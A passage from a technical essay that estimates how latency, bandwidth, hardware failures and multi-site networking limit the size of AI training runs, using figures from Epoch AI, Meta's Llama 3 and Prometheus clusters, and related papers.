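Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at Cerebras tested these relations on language models in *Power Lines* (2025). Because the critical batch size is defined by comparing runs that end at the same loss, they trained models on several amounts of data at each batch size, fitted a curve to the results and read off how much data each batch size needed to reach the target loss. The relations fitted well except for very small batches. In practice, data efficiency peaks at an optimal batch size, whereas the formula predicts that it always improves as batches get smaller. With a 610-million-parameter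 model and a fixed amount of data, the lowest loss was 2.563, at 252 text sequences per batch. The loss was 2.579 at 63 sequences, 2.637 at 2,016 and 2.891 at 8,064.

Bergsma and colleagues also found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the amount of training data and does not depend on the size of the model. They cite an earlier fit by Zhang and colleagues in which the critical batch size grows as the amount of data to the power 0.47, or roughly its square root. A hundred times as much data would therefore allow a batch about nine times as large, but training would still take about eleven times as many steps.

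This is why Gustafson's law only partly applies to training. Suppose a developer increases training compute 100-fold by making both the model and the dataset ten times as large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from a set of published models that the number of layers grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.27, so the larger model has 1.9 times as many layers. They assume that the batch size grows with the sixth root of compute, so here it grows 2.2-fold and training takes 4.6 times as many steps. The serial chain becomes 8.6 times as long, while the parallel work in each link grows only 11.6-fold. To finish in the same three months, the cluster has to complete each multiplication in less than an eighth of the time, even though each is more than eleven times as large.

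### Deriving the latency limit

A multiplication can't become arbitrarily fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed matrix multiplications of decreasing size on an A100, the Nvidia accelerator before the H100, using Nvidia's standard software. Below a certain size the time stopped falling and stayed at about 4.5 microseconds, because starting and finishing the operation took that long whatever its size. Exchanging the results with other accelerators takes several microseconds more. They therefore assume a minimum of 9 microseconds per multiplication, together with a batch size of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months of training. The largest possible run follows in five steps:

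1. A training step has 4 × 100 successive multiplications and takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months have about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on about 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. A common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a model with 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
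5. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

No number of accelerators could complete a larger run in three months under these assumptions. Such a run would also use the hardware very inefficiently. If a step takes only 3.6 milliseconds, the whole batch passes through the layers together, so the accelerators that hold each layer sit idle while the batch is in the other 99.

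To keep all the layers busy, the developer has to split the batch into microbatches. With one layer per pipeline stage, a schedule without idle time needs about two microbatches per layer, or 200. Each accelerator performs six multiplications per microbatch, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. At 9 microseconds each, 1,200 multiplications take 10.8 milliseconds, three times as long as before. The run has time for a third as many steps and tokens, so the model can be only a third as large and the compute falls to one ninth of the earlier figure. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give this limit on efficient training as 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

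An efficient run of that size would need more than 300 million H100s running at their peak rate. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it would reach the efficient limit around the end of 2030 and the absolute limit in early 2032. Today's runs are far from either limit. One multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B took about a millisecond, more than a hundred times the assumed minimum.

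### Bandwidth becomes a problem earlier

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph most emphasise their finding that, on the hardware available in 2024, limited bandwidth starts to reduce utilisation in training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Their simulator tries every way of dividing a run among a given number of accelerators and picks the fastest. For three-month runs on H100s, utilisation fell below 80 percent of what a single GPU can sustain at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is the output of about 2.6 million H100s running at their peak rate for three months, and at fivefold growth, training runs would reach that size in late 2027. The simulator assumes that machines never fail, so real clusters will probably do somewhat worse.

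The problem comes from splitting matrices between servers. Suppose each server holds a square piece of a matrix, d numbers on a side, and processes n tokens at a time. For each pair of matrices, its forward and backward passes take 6d²n multiply-adds for each piece, and it receives about 8dn words from other servers. If it performs C multiply-adds and receives B words per second, the arithmetic takes at least as long as the exchange only if

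d ≥ 4C/3B

For an eight-GPU H100 server, this works out to about 26,400. A square of that size has more entries than an entire 12,288-by-49,152 matrix in Falcon-180B. To keep more servers busy, a developer therefore needs wider matrices or more tokens per step, but the two together add room for parallel work more slowly than the run's compute grows. Extra layers don't help, because each added pipeline stage requires more microbatches, which leaves fewer tokens in each microbatch.

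Extra GPUs add no output once latency takes up all the available time, but they still help when bandwidth is the limit. Utilisation then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs, so a developer can double output by making the cluster 2.5 to 2.8 times as large.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated H100 clusters with better connections. The table gives the size of run at which utilisation falls below the same 80 percent mark.

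| H100 cluster | Largest efficient run, FLOP |
|---|---|
| Eight-GPU servers on a standard network | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, with all latencies cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Links as fast as those inside a server between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links everywhere and latencies cut tenfold | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and latencies cut tenfold | 9 × 10³¹ |

Racks of 72 GPUs fall between the first and third rows. A Rubin GPU does 16-bit arithmetic about four times as fast as an H100, and its connection to other racks is also four times as fast, so the smallest efficient piece of a matrix still measures about 26,000 on a side. But a whole rack now works on that piece, and it does arithmetic 36 times as fast as an H100 server. In the paper's simplified formula for bandwidth, the largest efficient run grows with the square of this speedup, which would raise the bandwidth limit about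 1,300-fold, to nearly 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Latency would then stop efficient scaling first, at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

That estimate is probably too high. For H100s with fast links across groups of 32 servers, the same formula gives 10³⁴ FLOP, but the full simulation, which also counts latency, gives only 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP even with fast links everywhere. The large racks therefore probably raise the efficient limit by a factor of 20 to 150. At the recent growth rate, this would postpone the fall in utilisation from late 2027 to about 2029 or 2030.

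### How much the assumptions matter

The arithmetic behind the latency limit reduces to

largest run ∝ (batch size × training time ÷ (layers × latency))²

Doubling the batch size or the training time quadruples the limit, so a tenfold error in either makes the result wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The assumed batch size of 4 million tokens is already low. SK Telecom used about 75 million tokens per step for most of the A.X K1 run, which used roughly a thousandth of the data in the limiting case. This choice doesn't prove that the batch was below the critical size, but experiments also suggest that large runs can use more than 4 million tokens. The fit by Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of about 30 million tokens for a run on 10 trillion tokens. It also defines the critical batch size more strictly, as the size at which a run needs 20 percent more data than the minimum,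 rather than twice as much.

This fit predicts a critical batch size of 1.2 million tokens for a run on 10.4 billion tokens, and a small check supports it. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on that much data with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The final loss varied by less than 0.001 up to 1 million tokens and by no more than 0.004 at 2 million, so the largest batch did little harm.

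Erdil and Schneider-Joseph kept both the batch size and the number of layers constant because they expected the two to grow at similar rates, in which case their effects cancel. If the batch size grows faster, the limit rises. Let the ratio of batch size to layers grow as compute to the power α, starting from a reference run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The limit then becomes

new limit = reference run × (old limit ÷ reference run)^(1/(1 − 2α))

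The table applies this to several estimates, with the number of layers growing as compute to the power 0.135. Under the 20-token rule, data grows as the square root of compute, so the exponent of 0.47 for data becomes 0.235 for compute.

| Growth of the batch size | α | Absolute latency limit, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| In step with the number of layers | 0 | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Compute to the power 0.167 | 0.03 | 7 × 10³¹ |
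| Compute to the power 0.235 (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.10 | 2 × 10³³ |
| Compute to the power 0.327 (DeepSeek) | 0.2 | 3 × 10³⁶ |

If the critical batch size rises with roughly the square root of the data, the latency limit is about a hundred times higher than the original estimate. The last row shows Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's optimistic case, based on a 2024 study by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They point out that a training run of that size would need more than the world's annual consumption of primary energy. At the H100's peak efficiency, it would need over 3,000 times that consumption, so latency would no longer matter in practice. Under the same optimistic assumption, their simulated limit on efficient training with ordinary H100 servers rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP.

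These exponents are hard to pin down. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) compares four formulas for the optimal batch size, the one that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. Their exponents range from 0.38 to 0.69. For 10 trillion tokens, one formula gives 15 million tokens per batch and another gives 76 million. Schaipp also fitted a power law to one large set of training runs and got an exponent of 0.58 with all the runs, but 0.47 without the largest runs for each model size. The optimal batch size is not the same as the critical one, but both estimates require extrapolating far beyond the data. The latency limit concerns runs on nearly 10¹⁶ tokens, about a million times as many as in the small check above.

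The number of layers is also uncertain. A.X K1 has 61 rather than 100. With its depth and batch size, the formula would allow a dense model almost a thousand times the baseline compute. For a mixture of experts, the formula divides the limit by the ratio of total to active parameters, which is about 16 for A.X K1, so the gain is about 60-fold. The limit could also be lower, because the simplified model assumes that attention runs alongside a layer's other matrices. Most language models run attention first, and if this doubles the length of the chain, the limit falls to a quarter. Shallower and wider models would raise the limit, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance they would lose.

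Many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect this to make latency worse, since more tokens mean more steps. Bergsma and colleagues argue that small models trained on a lot of data can be faster to train and easier to divide, because the critical batch size grows with the data. The two effects nearly cancel. At a fixed amount of compute, ten times as many tokens per parameter means 3.2 times as much data and a model 3.2 times smaller. The serial chain becomes 2.3 times as long if the batch size stays the same, but only about 1.35 times as long if the batch size grows in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power 0.47.

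Better hardware could raise the limit less than better algorithms could. A tenfold cut in latency, to 0.9 microseconds, would raise it 100-fold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that engineers can reduce latency further with anything like present technology, because 0.9 microseconds is only a few times an accelerator's own memory latency.

The latency limit is therefore real, but its value is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Most of the corrections raise it, and even the original estimate is 40,000 times the size of Grok 4's training run. The bandwidth limit is much lower, but a developer can exceed it by accepting lower utilisation.

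### Measured scaling

Published measurements come from clusters far smaller than the millions of GPUs in these calculations. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes the training of Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter Swiss model released in September 2025. In a scaling test from the model's original technical report, the engineers held the batch at 16.8 million tokens and increased the number of GPUs from 32 to 4,096, which reduced each GPU's share of a step from about 524,000 tokens to 4,096 tokens. At the largest size, strong-scaling efficiency was about 80 percent, meaning that 128 times as many GPUs trained the model about 102 times as fast.

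Under Amdahl's law, this result corresponds to a serial share of 0.2 percent on the smallest cluster. The speed-up over that cluster could then never exceed about 500 times, equal to the output of roughly 16,000 perfectly used GPUs. This limit is only a rough guide to larger clusters, because Apertus lost time mostly to communication, which engineers can reduce.

Coles and colleagues had to do so to reach 80 percent. The training software was sending gradients in many small exchanges, and the fixed delay of each added up even though the network had spare bandwidth. Combining them into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the total delay. Short control messages were also waiting behind bulk data whenever the network was congested, so the engineers gave them a separate priority class. After these changes, each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is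 about 300 trillion FLOP/s, or 30 percent of the 16-bit peak.

A less careful setup can do much worse on far fewer machines. *When Scaling Fails* (Gopalan and Ali, 2026) measured data-parallel training on 4 to 64 servers.

| Servers | Samples per second | Share of perfect scaling from 4 servers | Variation in step time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 100% | 2% |
| 8 | 1,980 | 97% | 4% |
| 16 | 3,600 | 88% | 9% |
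| 32 | 5,800 | 71% | 15% |
| 64 | 8,200 | 50% | 22% |

Gopalan and Ali attribute the loss to congestion and to slow machines, since in synchronous training every machine waits for the slowest. If each server has a 1 percent chance of a delay in any given step, at least one of 4 servers is late in 4 percent of steps, and at least one of 64 is late in 47 percent. They briefly held back servers that reached an exchange early, so that all the servers arrived closer together. This cut the variation on 64 servers to 9 percent and raised throughput to 9,100 samples per second, or 56 percent of perfect scaling.

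The paper doesn't name the GPUs, network or model, so its percentages are of little use for judging other clusters, but the pattern is more informative. Fitting Amdahl's law to the results gives a serial share of 3 percent for 8 servers and almost 7 percent for 64. The law treats this share as fixed, but here coordination overhead rose with the number of machines, so an estimate from the small cluster would have overstated the speedup from the large one.

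Apertus lost 20 percent over a 128-fold increase in machines, while the other cluster lost half over a 16-fold increase. The difference shows how much these losses depend on engineering. Neither result shows a point at which more GPUs stop helping.

### The limit set by the speed of light

Better software and switches can remove most delays, but not the time a signal takes to travel. Light travels about 200 metres through fibre in a microsecond. If half of the 9 microseconds in the latency calculation is available for communication, the machines that share one multiplication can be at most 900 metres apart. A circular hall of that diameter would hold about 15 million GPUs if each 72-GPU rack took up 3 square metres, including the aisles. This estimate leaves out the space for power and cooling equipment.

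If engineers cut the latency tenfold, the distance shrinks to 90 metres and the hall holds only about 150,000 GPUs. Faster operations allow more steps in three months, but a hundredth as much hardware can contribute to each operation. Machines farther away in the cluster can still work on different layers or different parts of the batch, because that work requires less frequent data exchange.

Fisher's bound on parallel computing is stricter for a flat machine than for one that fills three dimensions, because signals reach fewer processors in a given time. On a flat machine, the minimum time doubles when a task has eight times as many operations, compared with sixteen times as many in three dimensions. Markov points out that the bound undermines the N-fold speed-up in Gustafson's law. For example, in an abstract model with instant communication, the time needed to multiply two matrices grows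 only with the logarithm of their size, but in physical space the numbers have to travel farther as the matrices get larger.

Stacking the machines in many layers would bring them closer together. Markov calculates that a task taking at least t units of time on a flat machine would take at least t to the power 3/4 in three dimensions. But the number of layers would have to keep growing with the task, because with a fixed number, the time would eventually grow as fast as on a flat machine.

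Doubling the length and width of a flat hall makes room for four times as many accelerators, but signals take twice as long to cross it. If every accelerator contributes to each result, a result can include eight times as much arithmetic but takes twice as long to produce. Training depends on a long chain of such results, so a larger hall speeds up training only while the arithmetic takes longer than the signals do.

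## Failures in large clusters

Larger clusters also have more parts that can break. Synchronous training runs only as fast as its slowest accelerator, so when one fails, the others can't finish the all-reduce and wait until the software stops the job. Part of the model's current state may be lost with the failed accelerator's memory, so the software replaces the machine and restarts the whole job from the last saved copy of the model's state.

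Suppose that each accelerator causes an interruption once every *m* hours on average, independently of the others. The mean time between interruptions on N accelerators is then

M = m/N

Engineers at Meta collected eleven months of failure data on two research clusters. Jobs on eight GPUs averaged 47.7 days between failures. If that time shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs, jobs on 1,024 GPUs should average 8.9 hours. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's measured value as 7.9 hours.

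### Interruption rates and their causes

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, which is one every 3.1 hours, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on a single GPU would run for almost six years on average before an unexpected interruption, while a job on a million GPUs would be interrupted about every three minutes.

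The rate per GPU varies a good deal between clusters, as the table shows. The figures for OPT, an earlier Meta model, come from the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). The last two rows come from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), and the first of those two rows assumes eight GPUs per server.

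| Meta cluster or job | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 992 | 8.4 hours at most | 8,300 at most |
| Research clusters | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Later training job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Largest cluster in the study | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

Extrapolating from the 32,000-GPU job with the 1/N rule gives 50 minutes between interruptions at 100,000 GPUs, almost three times the 18 minutes that Meta reports. The rule works for jobs on similar hardware, but a new and larger cluster can have a higher failure rate per GPU.

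Prometheus, Meta's new cluster in Ohio, initially had much more frequent interruptions. Meta reported about 1,000 a day for every 8,000 GPUs in the first phase, or one per 190 GPU-hours, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов*. One cause was the wiring that joins 72 GPUs into a group. Each group has 5,184 signal links, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, and a slight loss of signal quality forced links to reconnect repeatedly. Meta now monitors the links continuously and stress-tests racks before using them.

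Within a year, Meta had cut the number to about 11 a day. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower rate of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while the cluster trained the Muse Wonder models, or about four a day for 8,000 GPUs. The two counts may cover different periods or kinds of event. Firmware fixes have since raised the interval to more than 54,000 GPU-hours, close to the figure for Llama 3. But a Blackwell GPU does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100, so Meta now gets more work done between interruptions.

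The next table compares the causes of unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run and the 32,000-GPU job.

| Cause | Llama 3 | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU processor | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU's main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal (PCIe) connections | Negligible | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
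| Server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Communication timeout | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Numerical or silent error | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Other | 65 (16%) | 127 (19%) |

Most interruptions come from the GPUs and servers, and few come from the switches and cables that connect them. The Llama 3 paper lists faulty GPUs' share of interruptions as 30.1 percent, but its counts give 35 percent. Meta reduced the share caused by faulty GPU processors by removing misbehaving GPUs quickly, and memory faults then became the leading cause.

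### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the job needs to resume, including the parameters, the running averages used to update them, and the position in the training data. Saving more often takes more time away from training but reduces the work that must be repeated after a failure.

Let δ be the time to save a checkpoint, during which training stops, and T the time between saves. Saving takes up a share δ/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so repeated work takes up a share T/2M. The total is

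lost share = δ/T + T/2M

which is smallest when

T = √(2δM), with a lost share of √(2δ/M).

If saving a checkpoint takes 30 seconds and interruptions come every 3.1 hours, the best interval between saves is about 14 minutes, and the job loses about 7 percent of its time, plus the time it takes to restart. In Llama 3's training run, more than 90 percent of the elapsed time still went into useful training.

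For a million GPUs with three minutes between interruptions, the formula gives a loss of 57 percent, but it is no longer accurate because it assumes that failures are rare during any one interval. A fuller calculation with randomly timed failures gives 47 percent if restarting takes no time. A one-minute restart raises the loss to 62 percent, and a ten-minute restart raises it to 98 percent because most restarts fail before they finish.

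A GPU can save its state to another machine's memory much faster than to remote storage, and training can continue during part of the copying. If saving stops the job for only one second, the loss from saving and repeated work falls to about 1 percent for the Llama 3 cluster and 10 percent for the million GPUs. The blog post *The Checkpoint Tax at 16k GPUs* (mohakchugh.is-a.dev) lists four systems from 2025 and 2026 that save at every step or every few steps. That would be impractical if each save stopped training for 30 seconds, but the square-root formula doesn't apply when training continues during the save.

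### Slow machines

An accelerator that slows down can do more damage than one that fails, because a slowdown doesn't stop the job and alert the engineers. If one GPU in a 16,384-GPU job takes 10 percent longer on every step, the others have to wait for it, and the job loses as much output as if about 1,500 GPUs had been removed. In a 2024 account of its maintenance methods, Meta describes slightly slow servers as "extremely damaging" for this reason.

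Finding the slow GPU is difficult because all the others appear slow too. Salpekar and colleagues compare how long each GPU spends in the exchanges. The slow one arrives last, when the others are already waiting, so it spends the least time there. Their software collects these times every 5 to 20 seconds and analyses them in under 5 seconds, even for more than 32,000 GPUs. It also traces complete stoppages. When the engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 of these in smaller jobs, the software identified the right server 97.8 percent of the time.

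Heat can slow a whole cluster. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the GPUs lowered their clock frequency in the midday heat.

### Silent errors

A defective chip sometimes returns a wrong number without warning. In data-parallel training, the all-reduce adds the resulting wrong gradient to the total, and every copy of the model applies that total. The next checkpoint contains the error, so a restart repairs the model only if engineers use a checkpoint saved before the fault.

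Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent errors, or one every nine days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate of one every week or two while training its Gemini models. At the Llama 3 rate, which includes only the errors that engineers noticed, a million GPUs would have one about every three and a half hours.

Many of these errors may come from a few bad machines. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 numerical interruptions in their table to seven servers, although some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers now run the same short training job on many servers, with settings that should make every result identical, and look for servers whose results differ.

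Training software can also watch for sudden jumps in the loss or gradients, as ByteDance's ByteRobust system does. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) points out that by the time a jump appears, the fault has already affected the training. Errors too small to cause a jump could go unnoticed, and nobody knows how many do.

### Spare machines and faster restarts

Developers keep spare machines ready so that a job doesn't have to wait for repairs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 servers, with four more in reserve because hardware failed almost every week. On Prometheus, each group of 72 GPUs has 64 in use and eight spares. The spares make up 11 percent of the GPUs, and the job still has to restart when a working GPU fails.

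Operators can prevent some failures by removing unreliable servers. Meta identified servers on its research clusters that repeatedly appeared in failed jobs. After it began removing them, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14 to 4 percent.

With such measures, full restarts work well on tens of thousands of GPUs. ByteRobust achieved 97 percent effective training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs, and Meta achieved 95 to 97 percent on about 32,000. At about 100,000, Meta's restarts took up to ten minutes even with spares ready. Setting up connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds on 98,000, and the first step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. If ten minutes out of every 18 were lost, the effective training time would be 44 percent.

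### Continuing without the failed machines

Data parallelism can prevent most full restarts, because each copy of the model can train without the others. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,304 H100s in four buildings into 12 groups of 8,192, each training one copy. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and the other 11 continue with a slightly smaller batch.

The repaired copy has to catch up with a model that changes every 20 seconds. It downloads the current parameters from a healthy copy while the others work on the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a gradient of zero to the all-reduce and receives the same total as the other copies. All 12 copies then apply the same update and end up with identical parameters.

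Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises effective training time from 44 to 80 percent. They assume that a failure stops all the GPUs for three minutes and leaves 11 copies running for another seven. Over 18 minutes, that gives

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80 percent.

The calculation rests on a single test, and the result may be too favourable. In the test, the failure stopped training for about three minutes, and the return of the repaired copy stopped it for another 100 seconds. The calculation uses a total of about three minutes because it subtracts two 45-second delays that the engineers say they have since fixed but had not retested. With those delays included, effective training time would be about 72 percent, still far better than 44 percent.

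Dropping copies could also harm the model, because the batch size keeps changing. In trials on 256 GPUs, the engineers removed up to three copies at a time, for up to 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more but returned to the level of an uninterrupted run. These trials used much smaller models, so they are only indirect evidence about a run on 100,000 GPUs.

Prometheus also isolates failed copies, according to ServerNews. Lee and colleagues report that the cluster spent more than 85 percent of its time on useful work during Muse Wonder's main training, and more than 90 percent during reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks. If these figures exclude the spare GPUs, the main training used about 76 percent of the installed capacity.

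### Whether failures set a ceiling

If every interruption stopped the whole cluster for a fixed time R, failures would set a ceiling. Apart from checkpointing losses, N accelerators would do as much useful work as

N × (1 − NR/m)

accelerators that never fail. This reaches its maximum at N = m/2R, when half of the time is lost. For a ten-minute restart and Meta's rate of one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours, the maximum is at 90,000 GPUs, and any GPUs beyond that would reduce the total output. The formula is somewhat harsh, because it charges a full restart even for failures that occur during another restart. If such a failure only makes the restart begin again, the maximum is at 180,000.

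Letting the other copies continue raises this limit but does not remove it. At Prometheus's latest rate, a million GPUs would have an interruption every 3.2 minutes, so a three-minute stop after each would leave almost no time for training. To keep the loss from stops below 5 percent, engineers would have to shorten each stop to about ten seconds, but Meta's test system waited 60 seconds before treating a GPU as failed. Missing copies would reduce training much less than three-minute stops. If repairs took ten minutes, about three of 122 copies would be out at any moment, a loss of 2.5 percent.

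Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* argues that checkpoints in GPU memory make training possible beyond millions of GPUs. These checkpoints solve much of the problem of saving progress, but Meta's measurements suggest that detecting failures and resuming work will be harder. No physical law requires a failure in one copy of the model to stop the others for minutes, and copies that synchronise rarely would have even less need to wait. Failures therefore waste computing time but don't set a fixed limit on cluster size, provided that engineers keep shortening the stops or making the hardware more reliable as clusters grow.

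Independent inference jobs avoid the problem almost entirely. Suppose a company runs each copy of a model on 72 GPUs. At Prometheus's rate, a copy fails about once a month and loses 0.02 percent of its time to a ten-minute restart, however many copies the company runs. Reinforcement learning includes a lot of independent inference, which may explain its higher share of useful time on Prometheus. Meta (2025) warns that silent errors can corrupt the output of inference as well as training, but a wrong result in one inference job doesn't spread to the others.

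## Training across several sites

In data-parallel training, the copies of a model exchange gradients only once per step, so they don't all have to be in the same place. Developers want to spread them out mainly because one location may not have enough electricity for the whole cluster. In *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, Shilov (2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join data centers in different regions for this reason.

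Tensor parallelism would not work over such distances. For a model with 100 pairs of matrices, it needs 200 all-reduces for every microbatch. Light takes 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of fibre, so the all-reduces between two sites that far apart would take at least a second per microbatch. With data parallelism, this delay occurs once per step.

### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, from October 2025, describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training network, which would use more power than any single site can yet supply. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect data centers near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Epoch AI doesn't expect these particular plants to be available, but uses them as evidence that a developer could find 10 gigawatts within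 such an area.

That much power would run about 51,000 Blackwell racks with 3.7 million GPUs. In about 100 days, at 30 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, they would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4's training run. The imagined model is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

Each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch. How long the sites can spend on an exchange depends on how long a step lasts, and that depends on the batch size. Epoch AI extrapolates the results of Bergsma and colleagues to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which gives

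number of steps = 2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million

time per step = 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds.

If an exchange takes no more than about 250 milliseconds, it adds at most 5 percent to the run, or five days. The sites perform the all-reduce by sending data both ways around the ring. Each partial sum passes along 22 of the 23 links, which takes about 24 milliseconds including the delay in the switches. Every link also has to carry almost a full set of gradients in each direction. With 16 bits per gradient and links of 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second, the exchange takes

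24 milliseconds + (72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second) ≈ 220 milliseconds.

A link of this capacity would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but it would cost little compared with the machines it connects.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fibre underground | $256 million |
| Fibre and casing, about 120 pairs | $32 million |
| About 240 switches at each site | $120 million |
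| Network in total | $410 million |
| Data center buildings | $90 billion |
| Racks | $150 billion |

The network estimate is probably too low because it leaves out the price of the transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Each link needs 7,500 channels of 800 gigabits per second, with a transceiver at both ends, so the ring needs about 345,000 of them. Epoch AI also puts the amplifiers along the route at $500 to $1,000 per kilometre. If that is the price for each pair of fibres rather than for the whole cable, the amplifiers would cost $290 million to $580 million. Even with transceivers at $10,000 each and the higher figure for amplifiers, the network would cost about $4.4 billion, less than 2 percent of the price of the buildings and racks.

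### Which assumptions matter most

The estimated cost of the network could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. The result depends much more on the batch size and the shape of the model. The table below shows the exchange recalculated with the same links and the same 100 days. In the last two rows, total compute also stays the same.

| Scenario | Computing time per step | Time per exchange | Exchange relative to computing |
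|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's scenario | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 5% |
| Batch of 360 million tokens | 1.6 s | 0.22 s | 14% |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | 80% |
| 4 trillion parameters, all active | 4.8 s | 0.03 s | 1% |
| 20 tokens per active parameter instead of 500 | 10.6 s | 0.98 s | 9% |

The batch of 360 million tokens comes from extending the fit by Zhang and colleagues to 2,000 trillion tokens, and 63 million is the largest batch that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. The difference between 1.1 billion and 360 million is well within the uncertainty of such extrapolations. Tripling the bandwidth would compensate for this difference, bringing the exchange back to about 6 percent of the computing time. Extra bandwidth would help less with a batch of 63 million tokens, because the signal delay alone would take 9 percent.

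A single campus would also need large batches. A batch of 1.1 billion tokens split across 3.7 million GPUs gives each GPU only about 300 tokens, so a much smaller batch would make it hard to keep them all busy.

Mixtures of experts are harder to train across sites than dense models, because the sites have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion parameters while the arithmetic for each token involves only 4 trillion of them. Training on many tokens per parameter makes it easier, because the model is smaller for the same compute. If the developer followed the older rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the exchange would take about twice as large a share of the time (last row of the table). The critical batch size would fall along with the amount of data, but each step would still take longer.

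Epoch AI makes one assumption that is too pessimistic, which is that computing stops during the exchange. In practice, the two can partly overlap.

It also assumes that engineers have already solved the problems inside each site, which may be the most optimistic part of the calculation. At Prometheus's latest failure rate, 3.7 million GPUs would have an interruption every 53 seconds, so the sites would have to keep running without a failed copy, as in Meta's test on 98,304 H100s. Even then, the largest site, with nearly 300,000 GPUs, would have an interruption every 11 minutes.

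A developer can't divide the cluster into ever smaller sites either. Each site on the ring has to send 12 petabits per second to its two neighbours, and each rack has network ports for 28.8 terabits per second. A site therefore needs more than 400 racks, which draw about 80 megawatts. The smallest site in the scenario is well above this minimum, with about 1,530 racks, but a ring of more than about 120 equal sites would not work with these machines and this model.

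### Reasons to prefer one campus

Despite this result, Epoch AI expects companies to choose a single large campus when they can get enough power for it. Long links add parts that can fail, and saving checkpoints, scheduling jobs and keeping the copies synchronised become more complicated. A company with several sites also has to get permits under different local rules, find skilled workers in many places, and get permission to lay fibre across state borders.

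A campus is also safer if training methods change, because any method that works between distant sites also works on a single campus. If researchers found a better method that needed constant communication, the owner of 23 separate sites could not use it at full scale.

Developers have to weigh these costs against the difficulty of finding several gigawatts in one place. Epoch AI expects individual sites to grow to about a gigawatt. For clusters above 10 gigawatts, it expects developers to connect sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Between those sizes, the choice between one site and several depends on what local utilities can offer.

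### What companies have trained, tested and announced

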